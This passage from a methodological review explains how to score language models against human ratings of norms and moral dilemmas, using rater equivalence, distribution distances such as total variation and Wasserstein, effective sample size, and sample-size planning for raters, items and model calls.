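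Scoring against individuals assumes that people's answers reflect what they think. Careless clicks violate this assumption, as Resnick and colleagues acknowledge, and the question format can also violate it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still pick one, and that models may resolve such cases differently from people. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic text. Common methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. A norm study could avoid some of this problem by letting people mark every answer they find reasonable.

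### Ratings on a scale

In the running example, the model's expected correlation is 0.88 with the average of all 40 people but only 0.57 with one random rater. Another person's correlation with that rater is 0.40.

Comparing the model's 0.88 with the person's 0.40 would be misleading, because the model is scored against a stable average and the person against one noisy rater. Resnick and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison. The model leads by 0.57 to 0.40 when both are scored against one rater, or by 0.88 to 0.62 when the person's score is leave-one-out agreement.

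Scoring against one rater instead of the panel average does not affect which model scores highest on correlation, because it changes every model's expected score by the same proportion. The ranking by squared error also stays the same, because a model's mean squared distance from individual ratings equals its squared distance from their average plus the variance of the ratings, which is the same for every model.

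With absolute error, the ranking of two models can depend on whether they are scored against individual raters or the panel average. In the fragment from the beginning, five people rated reading a private message aloud at 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1, with an average of 1.6. A model that answers 2 is 0.4 points from the average, compared with 0.6 for a model that answers 1. But the model that answers 1 is closer to the individual raters, at 0.6 points on average compared with 0.8, and three of the five gave the same answer as it did.

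### How many people a model is worth

Whether a correlation of 0.57 with one rater is poor depends on how well people do on the same test. Resnick and colleagues extend the comparison from one person to panels of any size. The researcher draws a panel at random, combines its members' answers and scores the result against a person outside the panel. Repeating this many times gives the expected score for that panel size. The power curve plots expected score against panel size, and the model's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve first reaches the model's score.

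In the running example, the average of $k$ people has an expected correlation of $\sqrt{\rho_k}$ with the true averages, and of $\sqrt{\rho_k\,\rho_1}$ with one other person:

| | Correlation with the true averages | Correlation with one other person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.632 | 0.400 |
| 2 people | 0.756 | 0.478 |
| 3 people | 0.816 | 0.516 |
| 6 people | 0.894 | 0.566 |
| **Model** | **0.900** | **0.569** |
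| 7 people | 0.907 | 0.574 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.632 |

The model falls between six and seven people, so its rater equivalence is seven. If $r$ is the model's correlation with the true averages, the exact crossing point is

$$k = \frac{r^2\,(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1\,(1-r^2)} = \frac{0.81 \times 0.60}{0.40 \times 0.19} \approx 6.4$$

Resnick and colleagues report fractional panel sizes directly. A panel of 6.4 people has seven members for 40% of the items and six for the rest.

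The equivalence becomes imprecise where the power curve flattens, because each extra person adds little. A model that correlates 0.85 with the true averages would be worth four people, and one that correlates 0.95 would be worth 14. The figure also depends on how much people agree with each other. If single-rater reliability were 0.20 instead of 0.40, the model with 0.90 would be worth just over 17 people.

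A model can also score below a single human rater. Resnick and colleagues examined a classifier that predicted how many people would call a news event "certainly accurate". Its equivalence was 0.48, so a researcher could do as well by asking one person about 48% of the events and using the overall rate of "certainly accurate" answers for the rest.

On absolute error, the model in the running example is also worth less than one person because of its offset. Without the offset, it would be worth eight people.

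One overall figure can hide differences between groups, so Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating it separately for each group that matters. Suppose the model's correlation is 0.90 with the true averages of the general public but 0.75 with those of people over 80, and that people over 80 agree with each other about as much as the public does. The model would be worth seven members of the public but only two people over 80, and a maker of care robots needs the second figure. The effective sample size of a simulated population is a different measure, because it concerns the whole spread of answers.

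### Better than most people, but worth only two

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of people a model beats and its rater equivalence, though for advertising rather than social norms. Thirty-six people in China rated from 1 to 5 how suitable ten kinds of advertisement would be at 31 places in chatbot answers, giving 310 items. Several language models rated the same items.

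GPT-5's ratings (the model has since been superseded) had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the average human ratings. On leave-one-out agreement, GPT-5 scored higher than 29 of the 36 people (81%). Yet its rater equivalence was only about two, meaning that it performed about as well as a panel of two people.

Both results can be true because averaging even two people removes much of their noise. In the running example, adding a second person raises the correlation with the true averages from 0.63 to 0.76. A model that scored 0.76 would match the average of two people and still beat nearly all of the 40 individuals. A product team choosing between a model and a small panel should therefore look at how many people the model is equivalent to.

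In the advertising study, adding people to the panel considerably improved its agreement with the group, while averaging several models' ratings helped only modestly. The researchers suggest that the models may be less independent of one another than people are, which is consistent with the errors that models shared in the study of American norms.

### How a weak panel flatters the model

Rater equivalence depends on how the researcher combines the panel's answers. A poor method lowers the panel's score, so it takes more people to match the model, and the model looks better than it is.

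The model that always says "appropriate" is an extreme case. It agrees with 60% of people, while the majority vote of three people agrees with another random person only 53% of the time. No larger panel quite reaches 60%, because there is always some chance that the vote comes out as "inappropriate". Compared with majority votes, the model is therefore equivalent to a panel of infinitely many people. But anyone who knows that most answers are "appropriate" can match its 60% by giving that answer every time, so the model is equivalent to a panel of zero people when compared with a method that uses this knowledge.

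Resnick and colleagues found a large effect in real data when they tested how well Reddit votes predict which of two images people prefer. They scored the predictions with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. When they used the share of panel members who chose an image as the predicted probability, Reddit's votes predicted as well as a panel of 11.41 people. This method made panels weak predictors because it turned a single person's choice into a near-certain prediction about everyone else.

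They then combined the answers with a method that learns from the other items how far to trust a few votes. If the next rater said "yes" on 90% of the other items with two votes for "yes" and one for "no", the method predicts a 90% chance of "yes" after those votes. This reduced the model's equivalence to 2.39 people. Resnick and colleagues prove that, with enough items, this method gives the panel the best possible expected cross-entropy score, and so gives the model the lowest equivalence.

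Average ratings can be overconfident in the same way. If the overall average in the running example is 3 and one person rates a behaviour 5, the best estimate of the behaviour's true average is 3 + 0.40 × (5 − 3) = 3.8, because an extreme rating is partly due to chance. If the researcher adjusts every panel's averages like this, using the reliability for that panel size, the equivalence of the model without its offset falls from eight people to six on absolute error. Its equivalence on correlation stays at seven, because moving all the averages towards the overall average by the same proportion does not change the correlation.

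The model should get the same recalibration as the panel if its users could recalibrate it in practice. Resnick and colleagues tested a classifier that estimates the probability that a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack. The classifier was equivalent to a panel of 4.24 people with its original probabilities, and to one of 7.63 after they calibrated those probabilities to match how often people saw an attack.

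## Matching the full distribution of human answers

Two robot behaviours can have the same average rating of 3 but get very different reactions. A robot that hums while it cleans may get a 3 from every rater, while one that tells guests to take off their shoes may get a 1 from half the raters and a 5 from the rest. To find out whether a model can tell such behaviours apart, researchers have to compare its answers with the full distribution of human ratings.

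### One respondent or a whole population

Before making that comparison, a researcher must decide whether the model represents a single respondent or a population. A single respondent's rating need not show how much other people disagree. If the model represents a population, its answers should vary as people's answers do, so giving the same rating every time is a failure.

The same answers cannot both match the distribution of human answers and agree as often as possible with individual people. Suppose 70% of people consider a behaviour appropriate. A model that always says "appropriate" agrees with a random person 70% of the time. A model that says "appropriate" on 70% of its attempts matches the distribution, but it agrees with a random person only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

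The most direct way to get a distribution of answers from a model is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put each moral dilemma to a model 60 times, using three wordings and both orders of the two options. Varying the prompt prevents one phrasing from deciding the result, but it can also make a quirk of the model look like a difference of opinion. For example, a model that always picked the first option would seem to represent an evenly divided population.

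Researchers can also read the probabilities directly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. The researcher can instruct the model to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", then take the probabilities of those two words and rescale them to add up to one. This gives the same result as endless sampling. However, some companies do not release the probabilities.

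Both methods depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If the probability of "yes" is $q$ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature $T$ it is

$$q_T = \frac{q^{1/T}}{q^{1/T}+(1-q)^{1/T}}$$

A probability of 95% at a temperature of 1 falls to 81% at a temperature of 2 and rises to 99.7% at 0.5. The model's apparent level of disagreement therefore depends partly on the temperature the researcher chooses, and most studies use 1.

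Researchers can also ask the model to answer as a different person each time, with a new age, gender or political outlook. Its answers then vary with the assigned person as well as by chance.

Finally, they can ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer. This tests whether the model can estimate how much people disagree, and doesn't require it to vary its own answers. A model that rates a behaviour 3 on every attempt might still estimate the human percentages correctly, so a poor result from repeated sampling is weak evidence that it can't. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* mentions that this approach has had some success elsewhere, but none of the studies below used it.

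### Measuring the distance

Let $p_c$ be the share of people who give answer $c$, and $q_c$ the share of the model's answers that are $c$. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c-q_c|$$

Total variation distance is the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change for its distribution to match the human one. It runs from 0 to 1. With only two possible answers, it is the absolute difference between the share of model answers and the share of human answers that choose a given option.

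In the running example, suppose 7% of people rate a behaviour 1, 20% rate it 2, 46% rate it 3, 20% rate it 4 and 7% rate it 5. The true average is 3, and the variance is 0.96, as before. A model that always answers 3 has the right average but a total variation distance of 0.54, because 54% of people gave another answer.

Total variation treats a 5 in place of a 3 as no worse than a 4 in place of a 3. Wasserstein distance takes the size of the mistake into account. If one imagines the model's answers as piles of sand along the scale, it is the least total work needed to reshape them into the human piles, counted as the share moved times the number of points it travels. For ratings from 1 to 5, it equals

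$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{4} |P_c-Q_c|$$

where $P_c$ is the share of people who answer $c$ or lower and $Q_c$ is the same share for the model.

Cross-entropy depends on how much probability the model gave to the answers that people chose:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \ln q_c$$

Here is how six possible models would score on the same behaviour:

| Model's shares of answers 1 to 5, in % | Average | Total variation | Wasserstein, in points | Cross-entropy |
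|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/20/46/20/7 (same as people) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.37 |
| 2/13/70/13/2 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| 20/20/20/20/20 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 1.61 |
| 0/0/100/0/0 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.68 | infinite |
| 50/0/0/0/50 | 3 | 0.86 | 1.32 | infinite |
| 0/0/0/100/0 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.14 | infinite |

Five of the six match the human average exactly. The second and third are almost equally far from the human answers by total variation, but the third puts far more answers at the extremes. Wasserstein distance reflects this difference, so it is usually the better choice for ratings on an ordered scale.

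The minimum cross-entropy depends on how much people disagree, so even a perfect match scores above zero. The score is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that someone chose, which can easily happen by chance when a researcher estimates the model's probabilities from only 20 sampled answers. The usual remedy is to add a little probability to every answer. If the model that always says 3 is given a 1% probability for each of the other ratings, its cross-entropy is 2.51, but with 0.1% each it is 3.73. Because the score depends so heavily on this arbitrary correction, cross-entropy works best when the model's actual probabilities are available.

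None of these distances would be zero between two groups of people. If two separate groups of 40 people rate the behaviour, chance alone will put them about 0.16 apart on total variation distance and about 0.25 points apart on Wasserstein distance. These values are the sampling floor, which rises to about 0.3 on total variation with only ten people in each group. A model that gave the exact population shares would still be about 0.11 from a sample of 40 on total variation, so a model at 0.15 is about as close as can be expected, while one at 0.54 is far off.

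### Moral dilemmas with divided opinion

Several studies of moral and social judgment have made this comparison, and they agree that models do worst where people are divided.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took the dilemmas in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite 22,451 posts in neutral language and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. They then collected as many judgments from each model as people had given.

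They measured the difference between the percentage of people and the percentage of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models, all now outdated. Drawing the answers from a mixture of models reduced it to 22. Giving the model a random age and gender on each attempt led to a slightly larger gap than for the GPT models without personas.

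An average gap of 25 points is about what a program would get by reporting a 50–50 split for every dilemma, because the dilemmas were spread almost evenly from an even split to near unanimity. Its largest errors would be on the dilemmas where people agreed most. A program that always reported unanimous support for the majority view would have about the same average gap, but its largest errors would be on the dilemmas where people were most divided.

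The models' answers were close to people's on dilemmas where at least 90% of commenters agreed. Where commenters were almost evenly split, the gap grew to 34 points for the GPT models and about 30 for the mixture. Chance explains only part of this, since two samples of 32 from an evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points. A model that always gave the same answer would be 50 points off, so the models did vary their answers, but much less than people did. They often settled on one judgment, usually "acceptable".

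Commenters choose which posts to answer and can read one another's replies, so their judgments are neither a random sample nor fully independent. The commenters also judged the original posts, while the models judged the rewritten versions, which may have lost important details.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave for their judgments. They used a language model to identify the values mentioned in each explanation and grouped these values into 60 kinds. The ten most common values made up 82% of the mentions in the models' explanations but only 35% in people's. Autonomy made up 22% of the models' mentions and under 6% of people's. So even when a model and a group of people reach the same verdict, the model may offer a much narrower set of reasons.

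The researchers then prompted the models with sets of values, drawn at random according to how often people had invoked them on similar topics. They report that this improved alignment by 64%. The method is useful for simulating opinion, but because it supplies human data, the improvement is not evidence that the models could already match the distribution without it.

### Advice on everyday conflicts

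In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 scenarios closer to everyday norms, in which someone asks for advice and has two options. In one, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit to being afraid too. For each scenario, ten people chose the option they thought was better. The researchers told 25 models to commit to one course of action, sampled 20 free-form replies from each, and used another model to match each reply to an option.

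In scenarios where people were evenly divided, the share of replies favoring an option differed from the human share by almost 50 percentage points for many models, the largest gap possible. On average, a model recommended the same option in more than 91% of its replies to these scenarios.

Some of this uniformity is an artefact of having only ten people per scenario. A 5–5 split can easily come from a population that leans 60–40 or 70–30. If every true level of support were equally common, a model that perfectly reproduced the population would give its more frequent answer about 64% of the time in these scenarios. That is far below 91%, so most of the uniformity is real.

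Consulting several models would not restore much of the variety. The researchers took one reply from each of ten models from different families, to match the ten people. Even on the questions that divided people most, an average of more than 83% of the replies recommended the same option. This agreement resembles the shared errors in the study of American norms, but here the models converge on questions that have no agreed answer.

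Models can also go against a clear majority. When at least eight of the ten people chose the same option, some leading models still recommended the other one 15% to 20% of the time. For example, nine in ten people would have the frightened manager stay composed, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting the fear. The small number of raters explains little of this, because under the same assumption as before, the majority in an 8–2 vote differs from the majority in the wider population only about 3% of the time.

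Newer models seem to vary their answers less. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on dilemmas in which helping someone means breaking a moral rule. For most developers, newer releases followed the rule more consistently than older ones, which often followed it only about half the time. This consistency can make a model a more reliable adviser but less representative of the range of answers a population would give.

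A survey of 132 people also tested how judgments on 20 of the dilemmas shift when the details change. Replacing a stranger with a relative or close friend raised support for breaking the rule by 12 percentage points, while spelling out the benefits raised it by 8. Most models reacted more strongly to the benefits. Models that agreed well with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did, so matching the human distribution in one situation does not guarantee matching it in a slightly different one.

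### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used a starker choice, in which two patients need the only available kidney and the respondent must pick one. In the main experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. People had answered 14 such questions in an earlier study, and the researchers put the same questions to each model 60 times. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

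Minority choices made up 17.3% of the human answers but only 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. The models also weighed the patients' characteristics differently. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

The researchers used questions from another study, with 150 human respondents, to see where the differences were greatest. When one patient was better placed in every respect, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted and people disagreed, most models often preferred the patient most people rejected. Varying answers too little and preferring the less popular patient both increase a model's distance from the human answers. If 60% of people choose patient A, a model that always chooses A has a total variation distance of 0.40, and one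 that always chooses B has a distance of 0.60.

Individual people may also be undecided, which is different from disagreeing with one another. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the questions, while the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", changed little overall.

Training on human decisions helped in part. The researchers trained four small open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58% of decisions correctly to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. When flipping a coin was also an option, the trained models began to choose it, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A model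 can therefore match how often people hesitate overall without having learned what makes them hesitate, so researchers should compare distributions item by item before averaging.

### Should one model answer like a crowd?

Comparing many answers from one model with answers from many people may seem unfair. A single doctor who answered the kidney questions 60 times would probably give nearly the same answers each time, and we would be alarmed if the doctor's choice between the same two patients changed from one day to the next.

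Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are not treating the model as a population. A hospital or company that adopts a model will query it repeatedly, so the model's answers form a distribution. They argue for comparing this distribution with the judgments of the people the model affects. If the model gives only one view, a reasonable alternative that many people hold is missing from every case, and the recommendation may look more authoritative than it should.

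This is a good reason to measure the distance, but not necessarily a reason for the model to close it by varying its decisions. If 30% of people would give the kidney to patient B, a model that chose B on 30% of attempts would match them perfectly, but chance would decide which patient got the kidney. A household robot that read private messages aloud one time in ten, because one person in ten approves, would be absurd for the same reason. In both cases it would be better for the model to be consistent and tell its users that people disagree.

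Taubenfeld and colleagues take a similar position. They call their comparison a diagnostic tool and do not argue that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the population. They worry that a model with millions of users pushes all of them in the same direction on questions where people are split.

The objection does not apply to simulated surveys, however. A company that replaces 1,000 respondents with 1,000 model answers is using the model to represent a group of people, so its results will be wrong if the answers vary too little.

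### Common sense, scored both ways

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting scored the same models first as single respondents and then as populations. Their human data came from 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, who judged 4,407 short statements between them. Each person judged 50, so a statement had about 23 raters on average. The statements included plain facts, such as "A ball is round", as well as proverbs, opinions from the news, and claims from political campaign emails.

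People said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers asked the same two questions of 35 models, ranging from small open models from 2022 to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Each respondent, whether a person or a model, gets two scores. Consensus is the share of statements on which their own answer matches the human majority, and awareness is the share on which they correctly predict that majority. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two. To allow for chance differences in the statements each person received, the researchers compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had judged.

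The median person scored 79.4%, and 25 of the 35 models fell below that. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and beat 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third. GPT-5 scored 75.7%, lower than the 80.4% scored by Flan-T5-XXL, a far smaller model from 2022. Within model families, larger models tended to score higher, by about 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size. But a model's score had no clear relation to how often users prefer its answers in head-to-head comparisons.

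People had a small advantage because each person's own answer counted towards the majority. When the researchers gave each model a vote as well, most scores rose by one or two points and the models' ranking hardly changed. Only one more model, a version of GPT-4, would have passed the human median score.

To treat a model as a population, Nguyen and colleagues took its probability of answering "yes" as the share of imaginary people who would agree. They used token probabilities where they could get them and otherwise asked each question between 23 and 50 times. They then scored each statement by how close it came to being common sense in that population. If $d$ is the share who agree with the statement and $a$ is the share who correctly predict the majority view, the score is

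$$m = \sqrt{2\,\left|d-\tfrac{1}{2}\right| \times a}$$

For example, 19 of 22 people (86%) agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 (95%) expected others to agree, which gives a score of 0.83. In GPT-3.5's imaginary population, 95% agreed but only 40% expected others to, so the score was 0.60.

Across all the statements, the best models' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.41 to 0.43. The scores from two random halves of the people correlated with each other at 0.60.

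That 0.60 compares two half-groups, so it understates the reliability ceiling, which is about 0.87 for the full group. This figure is approximate because a statement's score also depends a little on how many people rated it. The best model's 0.43 is about half of the ceiling, a weaker result than comparing it with 0.60 would suggest.

Newer models did not always match the human answers better. The correlation fell from 0.33 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for its GPT-4o. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, so their imaginary populations were nearly unanimous about statements that divided real people. The researchers suspect that the later stages of training, which reward particular answers, are responsible. A combination of all 35 models explained 36% of the variation in the human scores (a correlation of 0.60), which suggests that different models capture different parts of the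 human pattern.

The formula loses information about whether most people accept or reject a statement. A statement that 90% of people accept has the same level of consensus as one that 90% reject, so a model could score well on a statement even if its imaginary population held the opposite view. Total variation distance between the shares of "yes" answers would have revealed this mistake.

### Why everyday norms gave a different result

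These results seem to conflict with the study of American norms, in which the models outperformed nearly all the participants. The age of the models cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-5, and it still scored below the human median on common sense.

Part of the answer is that the two studies defined success differently. In the norms study, a typical person's ratings were far from the average, so a model that made steady, moderate estimates had plenty of room to do better. In the common-sense study, the target was the majority's yes-or-no answer. People matched it about four times in five, so models had much less room to do better.

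The question also differed, because half of each common-sense score depended on whether the model itself agreed with a statement, not on its estimate of other people's views. GPT-5 predicted the majority view correctly for 79.6% of statements but agreed with it on only 71.9%, so asking for its own view lowered its score by several points. But even its prediction accuracy was only about equal to the median person's overall score, so some other difference must matter too.

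The most likely explanation is the statements themselves. An item such as kissing in a cinema names a behaviour and a place, while "Eighty percent of success is showing up" can be read as a false statistic or as good advice. People were almost evenly split on it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement but correctly predicted that most people would accept it. The models generally did better on facts and statements about the physical world than on figures of speech and statements about social life. Norms are also part of social life, so the models probably did well on them more because the items were concrete than because of their subject.

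The results for imaginary populations are compatible with the norms study, which tested whether models could estimate averages. The correlation of 0.43 concerns which statements people agree about, and a model can be poor at predicting that even if it is excellent at estimating averages.

### How many respondents a simulated population is worth

A survey company cannot judge from a distance such as 0.25 how far to trust a simulated sample. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) converts the mismatch into a number of human respondents. This number applies to a simulated population, whereas rater equivalence applies to a single combined answer.

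Simulating more answers with a language model reduces random noise but not the model's bias, so the result looks more precise while being just as wrong. Suppose 40% of people would answer "yes" to a question, but a model says "yes" 60% of the time. With five simulated answers, the confidence interval (the range that should contain the true percentage) is so wide that it probably includes 40%. With 5,000, it narrows around 60% and excludes 40%.

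Huang and colleagues therefore choose the number of simulated answers by testing the model on similar questions that real people have already answered. For each question, they build one interval from the model's first answer, another from its first two answers, and so on. They choose the last number of answers before the intervals start to miss the human results too often. For a target of 95% coverage, they allow misses on 2.5% of the questions rather than 5%, because the human results are themselves estimates. They also widen all the intervals by a safety factor and later divide the chosen number of answers by that factor.

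To explain the result, they compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. In this analogy, the model contains some number of real people, picked at random from the population, and each query reaches one of them. Even a million queries would reveal only what those few people think. The number of people inside is the model's effective sample size.

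For yes-or-no questions, the size of the hidden group depends on how far the model's share of "yes" answers, $q$, is from the human share, $p$:

$$\Delta = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \qquad\qquad \text{effective sample size} \approx \frac{1.96^2}{\Delta_{95}}$$

$\Delta_{95}$ is the value that $\Delta$ stays below on 95% of the questions. When $p$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.6, $\Delta$ is 0.167. If $\Delta_{95}$ were 0.167, the model would be about as accurate as a random sample of 23 people, which would also come within 20 percentage points of the truth about 95% of the time.

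The formula penalizes models that almost always give the same answer. Suppose 90% of people say "yes". A model that says it 81% of the time and one that says it 99% of the time are both nine points off. If these gaps were typical of their 95% values, the first model would be equivalent to about 73 people and the second to only about five. When a model's answers barely vary, its intervals are very narrow, so even a small error puts the human result outside them.

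The researchers applied the method to eight models, all now superseded, on two kinds of question. On 385 questions from American opinion surveys, used to estimate the average attitude, GPT-4o did best and was worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, used to estimate how many pupils would answer correctly, all the models were worth around 20 people or fewer.

These numbers are probably too high. The experiments used wider, more cautious intervals than the formula above gives, which allows more simulated answers before the misses begin. With the published settings, GPT-4o's interval extends at least 0.36 points either side of its simulated average, on an attitude scale from −1 to 1. The average of a random sample of 58 real people would fall within 0.26 points of the population average about 95% of the time, even if opinion were as divided as possible. The figures are therefore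 safer for comparing models than for deciding how many people a model can replace.

These figures also apply only to questions like the ones used to calculate them. GPT-4o's figure of 58 people for political and social attitudes does not apply to mathematics, and there is no reason to expect it to apply to norms for household robots. To calculate a figure for those norms, a developer would first need real people's answers about a set of similar robot behaviours. For the attitude questions, the method checks only the average answer, so a developer who cares about disagreement would have to apply it to the share of people who object.

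## How many people and how many situations a comparison needs

Before a developer can score a model on household robots, it has to decide how many people to ask, how many behaviours to ask about, and how many times to query the model. These are separate sample sizes, and a surplus of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another:

| Sample size | What a larger one improves | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
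| Raters per item | The human average or distribution for each behaviour | Too few behaviours, or raters from the wrong population |
| Items | The precision of a score across behaviours | Noisy human answers to each item, or the wrong kind of behaviours |
| Model calls per item | The estimate of the model's usual answer, or of its distribution | Mistakes that the model repeats on every call |

### Raters per item

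The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a group from that of one rater. Solving it for the number of raters shows how many people a study needs to reach a target reliability $\rho_k$:

$$k = \frac{\rho_k\,(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1\,(1-\rho_k)}$$

In the running example, a reliability of 0.90 takes 14 raters, since (0.90 × 0.60)/(0.40 × 0.10) = 13.5. Some topics need far more. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how safe they would feel on streets shown in photographs of the English town of Huddersfield. The single-rater reliability was only 0.138.

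| Single-rater reliability | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 | Raters for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (running example) | 6 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.24 (word meanings in sentences, Kolling and colleagues) | 13 | 29 | 61 |
| 0.138 (street safety, Parkinson and colleagues) | 25 | 57 | 119 |

Huddersfield participants' ratings of the same photograph had a standard deviation of about 1.0, almost the same as in the running example. But the low reliability implies that the photographs' true averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.4, half that of the running example's behaviours. Ranking streets by how safe they feel takes many raters when the averages are this close.

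The figure of 57 raters is rough. The study's 494 photographs had an average of 7.4 ratings each, but 16 of them had about 64 and most had around five. Calculating with five ratings per photograph would raise the estimate of single-rater reliability to 0.18 and lower the requirement to 41 raters. The published numbers also contain a small error, because the reported ceiling is 0.737 but the square root of the averages' reliability, 0.525, is 0.725. Working back from 0.525 gives a single-rater reliability of 0.130 and a requirement of 61 raters.

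Very high reliability is not always worth paying for. Going from 14 to 29 raters in the running example raises the ceiling only from 0.95 to 0.98, and a researcher who knows the ceiling can correct for it anyway. Extra raters matter more when the average for one particular behaviour matters. To estimate that average to within $m$ points, with 95% confidence, takes

$$k = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_e}{m}\right)^2$$

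raters. With the running example's variance of 0.96, this is 41 people for a margin of 0.3 points and 369 for a margin of 0.1.

### Items

The precision of a correlation depends mostly on the number of items. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the correlation so that its sampling error is roughly the same size everywhere on the scale:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad\qquad 95\%\ \text{interval for } z:\ \ z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

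The researcher then converts both ends back with $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$.

Take the robot study with 16 situations, in which GPT-4 scored 0.82. This gives $z = 1.157$ with a margin of 0.544, and the interval for the correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.94. GPT-3.5's 0.54 in the same study has an interval from 0.06 to 0.82. (Both scores were averages of several Spearman correlations, so the intervals are only a rough guide.) For the running example's correlation of 0.88, the interval would narrow as follows:

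| Number of items | 95% interval around 0.88 |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.86 to 0.90 |

Adding more behaviours does not raise the expected score. A study with one rater for each of 10,000 behaviours would give a very precise estimate of 0.57, because that is the model's correlation with a single person's ratings. The interval applies to the correlation with the sampled averages, and dividing both ends by the ceiling gives an approximate interval for the correlation with the true averages. With 100 behaviours and 40 raters, the approximate interval is 0.84 to 0.93.

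It is better to test the difference between two models directly than to check whether their intervals overlap. Both models are scored on the same items and against the same noisy human ratings, so their intervals can overlap even when one model is better. Parkinson and colleagues tested the difference directly after choosing a new version of their system that had scored 44% higher than the old one on a benchmark of 49 images. On the 494 Huddersfield photographs, the new version's correlation with people's ratings was 0.250, with an interval from 0.165 to 0.330, and the old version's was 0.262. They found no sign of a difference (p = 0.84).

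The small benchmark may have given a misleading result by chance. But its images also came from another country and a different kind of camera, and adding more images from the same source would not have fixed that.

### Scenarios that share a behaviour

Fisher's interval assumes the items are independent, but norm surveys often combine a few behaviours with a few situations. A model that misjudges how people feel about flirting will probably be wrong about flirting on a bus, in a library and at work. Ten scenarios about flirting therefore provide less information than ten scenarios about different behaviours.

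If each behaviour appears in $b$ scenarios, and the model's errors on two scenarios with the same behaviour correlate at $c$, then $n$ scenarios are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(b-1)\,c}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 100 items in the running example were ten behaviours in ten situations, with $c = 0.2$. They would be worth about 36 independent items, and the interval around 0.88 would widen from 0.83–0.92 to about 0.78–0.94. The formula is meant for averages, so for correlations it is an approximation.

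Researchers can avoid the approximation by resampling whole behaviours. In the 90-society study, which covers 15 behaviours in 10 situations, they would draw 15 behaviours at random, allowing repeats, and keep all 10 scenarios for each one drawn. They would then recalculate the score, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the range covering the middle 95% of the results. Drawing scenarios one at a time would separate those that share a behaviour and make the score look more certain than it is.

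Eriksson and colleagues found that models understate the differences between societies, and they calculated intervals for this finding by resampling scenarios and by resampling behaviours. GPT-5's estimates varied 49% as much as the survey averages, with an interval of 42% to 57% when they resampled scenarios and 38% to 62% when they resampled behaviours. Across the four models, resampling behaviours widened the intervals by about 60% to 70%, which suggests that the 150 scenarios gave only as much information as 50 to 60 independent ones. The finding still holds, because even the wider intervals are far below 100%.

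Their other main finding, that models do better on behaviours people consider vulgar, is more affected by the small number of behaviours. Vulgarity varies mainly between behaviours, so adding situations provides little new evidence about it. For GPT-5.4, the partial correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was 0.51, but resampling the behaviours gave an interval of 0.08 to 0.65. Fifty behaviours in three situations each would have tested this better than 15 behaviours in ten, using the same 150 scenarios.

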